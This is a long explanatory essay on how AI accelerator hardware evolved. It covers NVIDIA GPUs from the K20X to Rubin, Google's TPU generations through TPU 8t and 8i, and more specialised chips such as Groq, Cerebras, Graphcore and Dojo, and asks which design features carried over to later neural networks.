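Dally attributes the improvement from the K20X to the H100 to four kinds of change. The factors appear in NVIDIA's own post about the talk, by Merritt, in *Heeding Huang’s Law*:

16 (number formats) × 12.5 (complex instructions) × 2 (sparsity) × 2.5 (manufacturing) = 1,000

The chips' ratings give almost the same answer, since 4,000 divided by 3.94 is 1,015.

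The factor for number formats follows from the way a chip multiplies. It multiplies each bit of one number by each bit of the other, so halving the length of both cuts the work to about a quarter. Going from 32 bits to 8 halves the length twice, which gives a factor of 16. "Complex instructions" means the dot product, the Tensor Core and their successors. Their factor of 12.5 is close to the saving of 14 calculated above.

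Manufacturing improved with the move from a 28 nm process node to a 5 nm one. That change alone would have brought NVIDIA's K20X to 3.94 × 2.5 = 9.85 trillion operations per second by 2022, less than half the speed of the 2016 Pascal chip and about one four-hundredth of the H100's rating. As Dally pointed out in *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, the spacing of the wires shrank by slightly less than three times between "28 nm" and "4 nm". That is a much smaller improvement than the names of the nodes suggest.

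The manufacturing factor of 2.5 probably understates how much better factories helped AI. Dally said in the same lecture that it measures performance per watt. Smaller transistors also left room for more cores and for the Tensor Cores. NVIDIA's top chips have also used more power over time, which none of the four factors covers. Comparing NVIDIA's ratings for the K20X with those for different parts of the H100 provides a useful check.

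| Part of the H100 and format | Trillion operations per second | Gain over the K20X in FP32 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cores, FP32 | 67 | 17× |
| Tensor Cores, TF32 (a shortened substitute for FP32) | 495 | 126× |
| Tensor Cores, FP16 | 989 | 251× |
| Tensor Cores, FP8 | 1,979 | 502× |
| Tensor Cores, FP8 with sparsity | 3,958 | 1,005× |

Judging by the ordinary cores, a bigger, more power-hungry chip of the old kind could have become about 17 times faster. That is much more than 2.5 times, but it still leaves most of the thousandfold gain to circuits and number formats that Kepler did not have.

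The last doubling, which comes from sparsity, is mostly theoretical. To use sparsity, engineers have to set two of every four neighbouring parameters to zero without making the model worse, which is difficult. Patel and Chen report that real matrix programs on Hopper gain far less than the promised factor of two, and that most AI laboratories ignore the feature. A 500-fold gain is therefore a fairer figure for most users, though it is still a peak rate.

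The division of the gain between number formats and instructions is also approximate. Dally gets his factor of 16 for formats by assuming a fourfold gain each time the numbers halve in length, but the H100 only doubles its speed between FP16 and FP8. The first figure measures the energy of a multiplier and the second measures the speed of a finished chip, so the product of the factors is more reliable than any one of them.

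By 2026 Dally had extended the comparison to Blackwell, which brought the gain to 5,000 times over 12 years. The factor for number formats had risen to 32 and the factor for manufacturing to 3. Sparsity still contributed a factor of 2, and the second die contributed another factor of 2. That leaves a factor of about 13 for complex instructions, almost the same as in 2023, so nearly all of the further gain came from shorter numbers and more silicon.

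### A slower trend across 102 chips

A comparison of two chips depends heavily on which two you pick. Del Sozzo and colleagues at MIT instead collected the ratings of 102 NVIDIA data-centre GPUs released between 2007 and 2025. They fitted a curve of the form Y = αe^(βt) to each measure, where t is time in years, so the doubling time is ln 2 / β.

| Measure | Doubling time (years) | Implied growth in ten years |
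|---|---|---|
| FP16 speed | 1.43 | 127× |
| FP32 speed | 1.67 | 63× |
| FP64 speed, chips with many FP64 cores | 2.05 | 29× |
| FP64 speed, chips with few | 3.79 | 6× |
| Memory capacity | 3.29 | 8× |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.41 | 8× |
| Price at release | 5.03 | 4× |

Over a decade, arithmetic speed grew about 16 times more than memory bandwidth. Generating text for one user depends mostly on bandwidth, so it sped up far less than Dally's figure might suggest. Shorter number formats helped, because the same bandwidth carries four times as many 8-bit numbers as 32-bit ones. Bandwidth rose about 30-fold when counted in numbers instead of bytes.

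Del Sozzo and colleagues object to "Huang's law", the popular name for NVIDIA's claims of very fast progress. The version they criticize, which NVIDIA presented in 2024, compares a Pascal chip doing 19 trillion FP16 operations per second with a Blackwell chip doing 20,000 trillion in FP4 with sparsity. That is a 1,000-fold gain in eight years, or 138% a year, while the fastest growth they find in any single format is 73% a year. Halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed, so without sparsity and with FP16 on both chips, the gain would be about 130-fold. Dally's comparison also switches to smaller formats, from FP32 to FP8.

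The objection is sound as a warning about forecasts. NVIDIA has gone from 32-bit numbers to 4-bit ones, and only two more halvings would leave a single bit. The gains from shorter numbers have to end, probably well before then.

This criticism is weaker when applied to the historical record for AI. If a network gives equally good answers with 8-bit numbers, its users get the full benefit of the faster arithmetic. The Next Platform's *Deep Dive Into Nvidia’s “Hopper” GPU Architecture* notes that earlier short formats were useful only for running trained networks, whereas FP8 could be used for much of the training of many models.

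Using short numbers also took research. NVIDIA's version of FP4 gives every 16 numbers a shared 8-bit scale factor, so each number takes up four and a half bits. Most of a network's values lie near zero, so software can choose a narrow range and cut off the few extreme values, which leaves finer steps for the rest. In the Singapore lecture, Dally said choosing this range well makes four bits almost as accurate as six.

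Only neural networks and other programs that tolerate imprecise numbers get this benefit. Dally's figure of 1,000, excluding sparsity, is therefore a reasonable measure of how far NVIDIA adapted its chips to AI, but a poor one of how much they improved at computing in general.

The MIT trend also mixes formats to some extent. Chips made before 2016 had no fast FP16 arithmetic, so Del Sozzo and colleagues entered the chips' FP32 speeds in the FP16 series. They acknowledge this and argue that those chips did 16-bit work at FP32 speed anyway.

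A bigger choice is whether to count Tensor Cores in the same series as ordinary cores. Epoch AI, a research group, kept the two apart in its study of 170 devices of many kinds and found that 16-bit speed grew by 36% a year, compared with 62% in the MIT study. Del Sozzo and colleagues combine them because both compete for the same space on the chip. That makes sense for a buyer of computing power, but separating them is more informative for judging how much of the graphics design survived.

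### Which parts carried over

Tensor Cores now do most of the arithmetic. NVIDIA rates Rubin's ordinary cores at 130 trillion FP32 operations per second and its Tensor Cores at 2,000 trillion in TF32, and far more in shorter formats. Ordinary cores, the kind that trained AlexNet, now matter very little for matrix multiplication.

The organisation around the arithmetic units is much older. A Rubin GPU is still an array of core groups, now numbering 224. NVIDIA's ordinary cores still handle threads (separate streams of work) in sets of 32, applying one instruction to the whole set. The register storage in each group stayed the same size from Volta to Blackwell. The shared memory that NVIDIA introduced in 2006 has grown and now holds blocks of data on their way to the Tensor Cores.

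Ordinary cores are also still needed for the steps between matrix products. Attention, for example, uses a function called softmax to turn the scores from comparing tokens into proportions. Softmax needs exponentials, which Tensor Cores do not calculate. NVIDIA explains that softmax can become a bottleneck as Tensor Cores get faster, as Amdahl's law predicts. It therefore made 16-bit exponentials four times as fast per core group on Rubin as on Blackwell.

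Dally argues that NVIDIA should keep its chips programmable. In the Singapore lecture, Dally gives the example of DeepSeek V3, a Chinese language model that compresses the data attention works on. A chip hard-wired for an earlier form of attention could not have used this compression. Dally has a commercial reason to favour programmable chips, but the 4-bit integers in Turing are independent evidence that it is hard to predict what AI will need.

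The array of processor groups, the handling of threads and the basic memory layout carried over from graphics. The Tensor Cores, short number formats, data movers and fast links between dies and between GPUs were effectively new, and most of the gain for AI depended on them. Even on the latest process node, a 2012 chip would have been far from competitive by 2022. But the 2012 design was still a valuable starting point, because it gave NVIDIA a working system of scheduling, memory and software that it could add a matrix unit to within months.

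## Did Google's AI chips outlast the neural networks they were designed for?

Google's TPUs are a clearer test than NVIDIA's chips of whether hardware carries over to later AI, because NVIDIA adapted its chips to AI while AI itself was changing. Google designed TPUs for neural networks from the start, and researchers then replaced most of the kinds of network Google had in mind. Vahdat (2026), in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*, traces the first design to voice recognition and language translation.

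In July 2016, multilayer perceptrons, plain networks in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next, took up 61% of Google's TPUs. Recurrent networks, which read a sentence or a recording one step at a time, took up 29%. Transformers did not exist yet. These networks, which are behind today's language models, use attention to process all the tokens of their input together. The Transformer paper was published in December 2017, and fifteen months later Transformers made up 21% of Google's TPU work. In 2026 they made up 74%, and recurrent networks had fallen below 0.5%.

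The figures up to 2022 come from *TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023), and the 2026 figures come from *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026).

| Type of network | July 2016 | April 2019 | Feb. 2020 | Oct. 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptrons and recommendation models | 61% | 27% | 25% | 24% | Not given |
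| Recurrent | 29% | 21% | 29% | 2% | under 0.5% |
| Convolutional | 5% | 24% | 18% | 12% | Not given |
| Transformer | None | 21% | 28% | 57% | 74% |
| Work counted | Inference | Both | Inference | Training | Training |

The table's columns mix inference and training. Recurrent networks still made up 29% of inference in early 2020, so part of their apparent sharp drop by 2022 may come from comparing inference with training. But the overall direction is clear, and individual models changed quickly too. Google released 43 versions of one recommendation model between 2017 and 2022, about one every six weeks, and its parameter count grew fourfold.

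### Why the first TPU was a poor base

Google built the first TPU in a hurry after estimating in 2013 that speech recognition would force it to double its data centres if people used voice search for three minutes a day. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes how the company designed, built and installed the chip in 15 months. Google made the TPU for inference only and bought GPUs for training.

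The chip's 256 × 256 matrix unit could do 92 trillion 8-bit operations per second, but its DDR3 memory supplied only 34 GB/s. To keep the unit busy, a program had to do about 1,350 multiply-adds (two operations each) for every byte of parameters it read from memory. Google's multilayer perceptrons did at most 200 and its recurrent networks at most 96, and together these made up 90% of the work. One recurrent network ran at 2.8 trillion operations per second, about 3% of the peak.

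The TPU still did its intended job well. On Google's mix of programs, it was about 15 times as fast as the NVIDIA chip in the comparison. Jouppi and colleagues estimated that it would have been about three times faster still with the NVIDIA chip's type of memory. Google had expected developers to use large batches, which would have raised the arithmetic intensity, but many of them wanted quick answers instead.

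TPU v1 was not suited to training. *Google's Training Chips Revealed* (Norrie, Patil and colleagues, 2020) lists what training requires beyond running a finished network. The chip has to store each layer's intermediate results, because it later works back through them to calculate corrections to the parameters. The numbers span too wide a range for 8-bit integers. Researchers also keep trying new ways to apply the corrections, but TPU v1 used a fixed circuit for the steps after each matrix product. Training also needs many chips working together, since even a single chip of TPU v1's successor would have taken 60 to 400 days to train one of Google's production models. TPU v1 had no direct links to other TPUs.

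### What TPU v2 changed

TPU v2, which entered service in 2017, kept the idea of a large matrix unit and changed nearly everything around it. Norrie and colleagues describe the redesign as a series of edits to the old chip. The engineers merged the separate buffers into one vector memory and replaced the fixed circuit with a programmable vector unit. They connected main memory to the vector memory instead of directly to the matrix unit. They also replaced the DDR3 with HBM, which supplied 700 GB/s, and added links to other chips.

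Jouppi and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the resulting block diagram still applies to every training TPU through Ironwood, the 2025 chip. Each chip has two large cores, which Google calls TensorCores. (NVIDIA's Tensor Core is only a matrix unit.) In each core, a scalar unit fetches very long instructions one at a time, each containing the operations for all the other units.

JAX's *How to Think About TPUs* explains that the core multiplies two matrices by copying blocks of both from HBM into vector memory, feeding them to the matrix unit and copying the results back. The core copies one block while it multiplies another. Software schedules every copy, whereas an ordinary processor's caches automatically keep recently used data nearby.

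The matrix unit multiplies BF16 numbers and adds up the products in FP32. BF16 uses eight of its 16 bits for range, compared with five in FP16, because Google found that range matters more than precision for neural networks. The vector unit handles the steps between matrix products, such as softmax. For larger jobs, four links connect each chip to its neighbours in a 2D torus, a grid in which each row and column forms a ring.

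### How the matrix unit multiplies

The matrix unit is a systolic array, a grid of cells that each do one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle. SemiAnalysis' *Systolic array* describes the TPU's version, in which the parameters stay in the cells while the inputs move through the grid.

A 2 × 2 array shows the method. Suppose the input matrix has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and the parameter matrix has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4). Each cell holds one parameter. Inputs 5 then 7 enter the top row of cells from the left, and 6 then 8 enter the bottom row, starting one cycle later. Inputs move right and running totals move down.

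| Cycle | Top left (holds 1) | Top right (holds 2) | Bottom left (holds 3) | Bottom right (holds 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 × 1 = 5 | Idle | Idle | Idle |
| 2 | 7 × 1 = 7 | 5 × 2 = 10 | 5 + 6 × 3 = **23** | Idle |
| 3 | Idle | 7 × 2 = 14 | 7 + 8 × 3 = **31** | 10 + 6 × 4 = **34** |
| 4 | Idle | Idle | Idle | 14 + 8 × 4 = **46** |

The totals in bold leave the bottom of the array and form the product, whose rows are (23, 34) and (31, 46). The array reads each input from memory once and uses it twice. According to the TPU v4 paper, a 128 × 128 array uses each input 128 times, while the 4 × 4 units of NVIDIA's A100 use it four times. Reusing inputs saves energy because reading a large on-chip memory takes much more power than arithmetic.

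The 2 × 2 array takes N + 2 cycles to process N rows of inputs, so its cells are busy half the time with two rows and 98% of the time with 100. The matrices also have to be large enough to fill the grid. In 2017, Jouppi and colleagues modelled a 512 × 512 array and found that it would slow Google's programs slightly. One recurrent network used a 600 × 600 matrix, which the existing array covered in nine steps taking a total of 18 microseconds. The larger array needed only four steps, but each took four times as long, for a total of 32 microseconds.

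Google made TPU v2's arrays smaller, at 128 × 128. Norrie and colleagues calculated that four of these would get 1.6 times the utilization of one 256 × 256 array with the same number of multipliers. Google later made the arrays larger again, and Ironwood has 256 × 256 arrays that can work as 512 × 512 arrays in FP8. Presumably the matrices in Google's models had grown enough to fill them.

### Running Transformers on an older design

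A systolic array multiplies matrices in the same way whatever network they come from. Transformers also suit it well because they process many tokens at once, which gives the array many rows of inputs, whereas a recurrent network has to finish one step before starting the next. Google was lucky, although researchers may have favoured Transformers partly because they ran well on the available chips.

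There is good evidence that the design was competitive on the new workload. Google began work on TPU v4 two years before the GPT-3 paper made large language models popular. It then trained PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter language model, on TPU v4s for 50 days at 57.8% of their peak speed. In MLPerf, an industry benchmark, TPU v4 trained BERT, an earlier Transformer, 1.15 times as fast as the same number of A100s. Google measured an average power of 197 watts for the TPU and 380 for the A100 on this task.

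TPU v3 was less successful. Jouppi and colleagues left its results for large language models out of their 2023 comparison. They explained that the chip's fixed 2D torus made it hard to divide such models efficiently among chips. They also had too few TPU v3s to train large models in a reasonable time.

TPU v4 arranged its chips in a 3D torus instead of a 2D one. The number of links crossing the middle of a network of N chips grows as N^(1/2) in a 2D torus and as N^(2/3) in a 3D one. At TPU v4's full size of 4,096 chips, the 3D torus has four times as many of these links. Google also added optical switches, which use tiny mirrors to redirect light between racks, so that users could choose the network's shape for each job. With a better shape and a better division of the work, one language model ran 2.3 times as fast as in a novice's first attempt.

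### New jobs for the SparseCore

Every training TPU through Ironwood also has a SparseCore, a small processor for the recommendation models that Google uses for advertising, search ranking and YouTube. Google kept the SparseCore secret until 2023.

These models represent words, videos and other items as embeddings, lists of numbers stored in large tables. A table might have 80,000 rows, one per word, with 100 numbers in each. Processing a training example involves looking up only a few rows, scattered across the table, and doing very little arithmetic on them. TensorCores are a poor match for these lookups because they handle large, regular blocks of numbers. One model's tables can take up several terabytes in total, so Google spreads them over many chips.

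The SparseCore has 16 tiles, each with its own channel to HBM. In each tile, one unit fetches the scattered rows, a small programmable vector unit combines them, and a third unit writes the updated values back. The SparseCores use about 5% of the chip's area and power. When Google moved the embeddings to the host processors' memory, a recommendation model on TPU v4 ran five to seven times slower.

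Transformers need such lookups much less, but training them across many chips involves other irregular data movement. In an all-reduce, for example, the chips add up their separate corrections to each parameter and all receive the total. Google used the SparseCore for this work because it already had access to HBM and the links between chips, and could run alongside the TensorCores. It also picks the largest values from a list and does some small operations in decode. Jouppi and colleagues report that Google made the SparseCore more general with each generation. Its programmable vector unit probably made that easier than a fixed lookup circuit would have.

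The SparseCore remained useful for its original purpose, since recommendation models still made up about a quarter of Google's training work in 2022. It also used little of the chip's area and power. Special circuits for recurrent networks would have been a much worse bet in the same years. According to the 2023 paper, they would have been of little use once those networks fell out of favour.

### How much stayed the same

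Jouppi and colleagues name six early decisions that lasted in TPUs and that other AI chipmakers also adopted. The table lists them in the paper's order of importance.

| Feature | TPU v1 (2015) | TPU v2 (2017) | Ironwood (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systolic arrays | 256 × 256 | 128 × 128 | 256 × 256 |
| Short floating-point numbers with a wide range | No | BF16 | BF16 and FP8 |
| HBM | No | 16 GiB | 192 GiB |
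| Custom high-speed links | No | 4 per chip | 6 per chip |
| On-chip memory under software control | 28 MiB | 32 MiB | 128 MiB |
| Vector units | No | Two limited arithmetic units per lane | Four general ones per lane |

TPU v1 had only two of the six features, so the lasting design dates from Google's second attempt. The authors, who work for Google, also picked the features after seeing which ones had lasted. Google has an advantage over most chip makers because it also controls many of the models that run on its chips. According to Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs*, the company designed its newest chips with Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory. It has also used automated search to fit models to the hardware. In one case, the search shifted a recommendation model's work between the chip's SparseCores and TensorCores, which made the model more than 10% faster.

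Adoption of these features by Google's rivals is better evidence, because Google does not choose what they build. NVIDIA's chips came to share most of the features and also handled the move to Transformers. This suggests that TPUs lasted mainly because neural networks kept using large matrix products, and less because of anything particular to Google's layout. Google's nearly 100 outside TPU customers, which according to Vahdat include AI laboratories and trading firms, are another sign that the chips can run models Google did not design.

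The layout varied slightly more than the 2026 paper suggests. According to the 2023 paper, the two TensorCores of TPU v4 shared 128 MiB of memory in addition to HBM, whereas the 2026 paper describes the cores in every training TPU as sharing only HBM. The extra memory made Google's programs 1.2 times faster on average, and one recurrent network twice as fast. The specifications for the next training chip, TPU v5p, instead list a vector memory four times as large as v4's.

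Although the layout stayed the same, peak speed rose 100-fold, from 46 trillion operations per second in BF16 to 4,614 trillion in FP8. In BF16 alone, it rose 50-fold. Bandwidth grew only about tenfold, so the newer chips have less bandwidth per operation at peak speed.

| Chip | Peak speed (trillion operations per second) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Crossover (operations per byte) |
|---|---|---|---|
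| TPU v2 | 46 (BF16) | 700 | 66 |
| TPU v3 | 123 (BF16) | 900 | 137 |
| TPU v4 | 275 (BF16) | 1,200 | 229 |
| TPU v5p | 459 (BF16) | 2,765 | 166 |
| Ironwood | 2,307 (BF16) | 7,300 | 316 |

A program that does 100 operations per byte could use all of TPU v2's arithmetic capacity but only about a third of Ironwood's. It would still run up to 16 times faster on Ironwood.

A stable design let Google reuse much of its software, including the XLA compiler, but did not keep the old machines competitive. A full TPU v4 system has about 96 times the peak speed of a full TPU v2 system. At the same efficiency, a job that took the newer system 50 days would take the older one about 13 years, even if the model fitted in its memory.

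### The newest generation

In April 2026, Google announced two eighth-generation chips, TPU 8t for training and TPU 8i for inference. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) describes both.

TPU 8t largely keeps the layout of earlier TPUs, with matrix and vector units, HBM, SparseCores and a 3D torus that now connects up to 9,600 chips. Google added FP4 arithmetic and a circuit for language model decoding. ServeTheHome's *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) calls the block diagram "very similar to past designs".

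TPU 8i departs further from the earlier design. Google replaced Ironwood's four SparseCores with a dedicated engine for all-reduce and similar operations, which cuts their on-chip delay to a fifth. The SparseCore could handle these operations as a second job, but a circuit built for them is much faster. Google also tripled the on-chip memory to 384 MB, so that more of each conversation's stored results can stay on the chip during decode.

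Google also replaced the torus network in TPU 8i with one called Boardfly. Many current language models are mixtures of experts, which send each token to a few of many specialised subnetworks, often on distant chips. In an 8 × 8 × 16 torus, a message may have to travel halfway round a ring in each dimension, which takes 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops. Boardfly connects groups of chips directly and needs at most seven.

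TPU 8i is a substantial redesign, but it still counts as a continuation under the list of six features, because it has custom links and the list does not specify how they connect the chips. The more specific claim, that one block diagram fits every generation, is now much more accurate for Google's training chips than for its inference chips.

The division between training and inference chips is not strict, however. In November 2026 Google added TPU 8i Max, which has twice the computing power and memory of TPU 8i, and TPU 8tx, which runs models on confidential data. *Google advances agentic AI custom silicon expanding TPU family* (Dotson, 2026) reports that Google based TPU 8tx, an inference chip, on the training chip's architecture.

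## What became of chips built for a narrower workload?

NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs are the accelerators that succeeded, so judging by them alone makes carrying hardware over to later AI look easier than it is. Jouppi and colleagues report that in the 18 months after Google revealed the first TPU in 2016, investors put $1.5 billion into 45 startups making chips for neural networks. The number of startups later passed 100, but few became large suppliers.

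Hooker's rule of thumb is that chips like these pay off only if they stay in use for more than three years. The Connection Machine, an earlier AI machine from 1985, suited logic programming, then a leading approach to AI, but was a poor match for neural networks. Its maker went bankrupt after losing its US defence funding.

The chips below run from the least programmable to the most.

### Circuits with one job

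A Bitcoin-mining ASIC is the extreme case. Miners search for a number that, combined with a block of transactions and put through a scrambling function called SHA-256 twice, gives a result below a set target. SHA-256 consists of additions, bit rotations and logical operations in a fixed order. The ASIC has many copies of a circuit that performs these steps, with no multipliers and no way to reorder the steps. It can't multiply matrices, so it fails even the weakest test of carry-over to AI.

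Mining ASICs also quickly become obsolete for mining itself. Bitmain's S9, from 2016, uses about 98 joules per trillion hashes, while its S21, from 2023, uses about 17.5. Mining companies could offer AI firms their sites and power connections, but not their chips.

Taalas, a Canadian startup, has tried something similar with a language model. In February 2026 it showed a chip with the parameters of Llama-3.1-8B built into its circuits, and said the chip produced about 17,000 tokens per second for one user. Chen's H100 produced 62 on the same model. Part of Taalas's lead comes from shortening many of the parameters to 3 bits, which lowers quality somewhat.

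The model was already about 19 months old when the chip appeared, and each new model requires a new chip. Taalas says it can produce one in about two months by changing only two layers of the design. If that works at scale, a chip might pay for itself well within Hooker's three years, and whether it could run later models would matter much less to its owner.

In 2024 Etched announced Sohu, a somewhat more flexible chip that runs only Transformers but can load different ones. The bet on Transformers has held up so far, and the more immediate risk is a change within them. DeepSeek's compressed attention, which Dally used as an argument for programmable chips, is the kind of change that could cause problems for a design with too much of the calculation fixed.

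### Too little memory

Groq, a startup founded by a former TPU engineer, made a chip that could run many kinds of neural network but had to keep all of a network's parameters in on-chip memory. *Think Fast* (Abts, Ross et al., 2020) describes the design and reports tests on ResNet50, an image classifier. At one byte each, ResNet50's parameters, about 25 million in total, take up about a ninth of the chip's memory of about 230 MB.

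Most parallel chips consist of many similar cores, each with its own arithmetic, memory and control. Groq divided its chip into vertical slices that each do one job, such as storing data or multiplying matrices. Instructions move up a slice while data move across the slices. To add two lists of numbers, two memory slices send the lists across the chip, an arithmetic slice adds them as they pass, and a memory slice stores the result.

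Groq's compiler calculates in advance the clock cycle in which each piece of data will arrive. The chip therefore needs no caches, and the circuits that issue instructions take up less than 3% of its area. The chip can load about 400,000 parameters into its matrix units in fewer than 40 cycles, or about 44 billionths of a second.

Abts and colleagues classified 20,400 images per second on Groq's chip, about four times the rate of the GPUs and other accelerators they compared it with. They fed in one image at a time, which suits the chip because GPUs are more efficient with batches.

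Language models then outgrew the chip's memory. A model with 70 billion one-byte parameters takes up 70 GB, so with 230 MB of memory on each chip, the parameters alone need 305 chips. Other companies that relied on on-chip memory had the same problem.

| Chip | Memory used for parameters | Chips needed to hold 70 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Groq, first chip | 230 MB on chip | 305 |
| Tesla D1 | 440 MB on chip | 160 |
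| Groq 3 (2026) | 500 MB on chip | 140 |
| Graphcore, second IPU | 900 MB on chip | 78 |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 44 GB on chip | 2 |
| NVIDIA H100 | 80 GB of HBM | 1 |

In practice Groq used even more chips. TinyML's *Real-Time AI with Groq's LPU* cites a Groq engineer's statement that the company's Llama-2-70B demonstration ran on 576 of them. Together they hold 132 GB, slightly less than the model's parameters need at two bytes each, so Groq must have stored at least some of the parameters in a shorter format. At the list price of $20,000 per card, the cluster would have cost $11.5 million, although Groq presumably paid far less to make it.

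Patel and Nishball (2024), in *Groq Inference Tokenomics*, count 576 chips in Groq's system for Mixtral, a model that fits on one H100 if it serves only a few users. The Groq system also needed 144 host processors.

Better factories would not have solved this because, as Jouppi and colleagues note, on-chip memory has shrunk more slowly than logic circuits. The memory on Groq's chips grew from 230 MB to 500 MB between 2020 and 2026, while a 70-billion-parameter model is about 2,700 times the size of ResNet50.

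Graphcore, a British company, expected AI to need many small, irregular calculations. Its second chip, which it called an intelligence processing unit (IPU), divided 900 MB of on-chip memory among 1,472 small cores. Graphcore also attached ordinary memory outside the chip, but that was far slower. The models that succeeded relied instead on large, regular matrix products. SoftBank bought the company in 2024, reportedly for less than investors had put into it.

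Tesla designed its Dojo computer to train driving networks on video. Training takes more memory than inference because a common training method stores about 16 bytes for each parameter, including running averages of past corrections. At that rate, a 70-billion-parameter model would need 1.12 TB, or the memory of 2,546 of Tesla's D1 chips. Tesla planned a full machine with 3,000 of these chips and slower HBM around the edges.

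Tesla may have ended Dojo for reasons other than memory. When the company disbanded the team in August 2025, its chief executive, Elon Musk, said it made no sense to develop two chip designs because the one for Tesla's cars could also do some training. In January 2026 Musk said work on a third Dojo would start after all.

### Why on-chip memory later paid

On-chip memory is small but extremely fast, which suits generating text for one user, a task limited mainly by memory bandwidth. In August 2023 Groq (2023) announced that its first-generation chips were running Llama-2-70B at more than 240 tokens per second per user. Abts and colleagues had tested the same chips on image classification. According to More Than Moore's *NVIDIA Introduces Groq LP30 and LPX Nodes* (2026), Groq built them for convolutional networks and later adapted them to Transformers.

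A single H100 takes at least 21 ms to read 70 GB, which limits it to 48 tokens per second. Eight H100s sharing the work could generate at most about 380, so Groq's speed came partly from using hundreds of chips.

By the roofline rule, the newer Groq 3 suits the task well. More Than Moore lists 1,200 trillion FP8 operations per second and a bandwidth of 150 TB/s, which puts the crossover at 8 operations per byte, about the same as the GTX 580's. Rubin's crossover is about 910 in FP8. Generating text for one user with one-byte parameters takes about two operations per byte, so it can use up to a quarter of Groq 3's arithmetic capacity but only about 0.2% of Rubin's.

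NVIDIA sells Groq 3 in racks of 256 chips. NVIDIA (2026) announced in August that the racks were in full production and had generated 3,400 tokens per second with Gemma 4 31B, a 31-billion-parameter model. One Rubin GPU would need at least 1.6 ms to read 31 GB of parameters, at one byte each, so it could not exceed about 620 tokens per second unless it produced several tokens per read.

A rack still has only 128 GB of on-chip memory, less than one leading GPU has in HBM, so NVIDIA splits the work between GPUs and Groq chips. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA's Groq 3 LPU Accelerators for Heterogeneous AI Compute* (2026) explains that GPUs handle the prompt and, during decode, the attention step, which uses the stored results of the conversation. The Groq chips do most of the rest. The combination is up to five times faster for each user at the top of NVIDIA's range, but total tokens per watt fall as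 the Groq chips take on more of the work.

Groq therefore needed customers who would pay extra for speed. In early 2024 Patel and Nishball estimated that Groq's chips cost less per token than NVIDIA's when both companies set up their systems for speed. When the aim was to serve as many users as possible, NVIDIA's system produced about ten times as many tokens per dollar of components. Companies selling access to models saw no market for faster answers at ten times the price, and Groq was charging just $0.27 per million tokens.

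More Than Moore reports that by March 2026 NVIDIA was aiming Groq 3 at customers willing to pay more than $100 per million tokens. The difference is largely due to AI agents, which write code and use other software in long sequences of steps. A person can read only so fast, but an agent can start each step as soon as the last one finishes.

Groq's owners did very well out of the change, at least on paper. *Nvidia challenger Groq just raised $640 million for its AI chips* (Goldman, 2024) reports a valuation of $2.8 billion. In December 2025 NVIDIA licensed Groq's technology and hired its founder and other staff, in a deal estimated at about $20 billion. *Former Groq engineers sue board over $20 billion Nvidia deal* (Downing, 2026) reports that former engineers have since sued Groq's board, alleging that it kept billions from other shareholders. Groq still exists as a cloud company and plans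 to install NVIDIA's version of Groq's chips.

Cerebras makes one chip from nearly a whole silicon wafer, which is usually cut into many chips. For the current version, the WSE-3, Cerebras lists 44 GB of on-chip memory with a bandwidth of 21,000 TB/s. The company first sold its machines mainly for training and began offering fast inference in 2024.

24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026) reports that Cerebras's revenue from cloud and other services rose 265% in a year to $142 million in the third quarter, while hardware sales fell from $97 million to $69 million. The company has $26.1 billion in contracted work still to deliver. The Next Web (2026) puts Cerebras's agreement with OpenAI alone at more than $10 billion.

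It is too early to call Cerebras a secure success. It lost money in the third quarter, and its shares were trading below their IPO price before it reported those results. Tom's Hardware's *Cerebras files for IPO* notes that two customers accounted for 86% of its revenue when it filed.

### More general chips

Intel's Nervana training chip had the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that Groq's chip lacked. Intel bought the startup Nervana in 2016 and launched the chip in 2019 with 32 GB of HBM, BF16 arithmetic, matrix units and fast links to other chips. Its specifications included most of the six features that Jouppi and colleagues found in successful training chips. But it arrived two years after TPU v2 and Volta, and Intel dropped it within weeks of buying a rival startup, Habana, in December 2019.

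The Cell processor was less specialised. Sony, Toshiba and IBM developed it for the PlayStation 3, which went on sale in November 2006, the same month as NVIDIA's G80. Cell had one ordinary core and eight smaller ones for parallel arithmetic, each with 256 KB of local memory. Programmers had to schedule every transfer into that memory themselves. One 256 × 256 matrix of FP32 numbers would have filled a small core's local memory, leaving no room for the program.

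Cell found a second workload in scientific computing. IBM used a modified version in Roadrunner, which in 2008 became the first supercomputer to exceed 1,000 trillion FP64 operations per second. Cell did not then move into AI. IBM stopped developing the design, and Sony chose an AMD processor for the PlayStation 4. Google later used software-controlled memory successfully in TPUs, but its compiler did the scheduling that Cell had left to programmers. The games market funded both Cell and the G80, so such funding was not enough to bring a chip into AI.

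GPUs bought to mine Ethereum, another cryptocurrency, were much easier to repurpose. Each mining attempt read about 8 KB from a data set of several gigabytes, so speed depended on memory bandwidth. NVIDIA's RTX 3080, with 760 GB/s of bandwidth, could make at most about 93 million attempts per second. Ethereum ended mining all at once in September 2022.

The gaming GPUs used in cryptocurrency mining still had Tensor Cores and CUDA, so owners could sell them to gamers or run small AI models on them. An RTX 3080 usually has 10 GB of memory, so a 70 GB model would need at least seven. Many mining rigs also connected each card through a single narrow link, because mining moves very little data between cards. Splitting a large model across cards requires much more data transfer, so the cards were more useful for AI than the rigs were. NVIDIA's mining-only cards had no display outputs, so most gamers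 could not use them.

Intel's Xeon Phi was the most general of these chips. It grew out of Larrabee, a planned graphics chip made of many small x86 cores, the type used in PCs. Intel cancelled Larrabee as a consumer product in 2009 and adapted the design for scientific computing. China's Tianhe-2 used 48,000 Xeon Phi cards and was the world's fastest supercomputer from 2013 until 2016.

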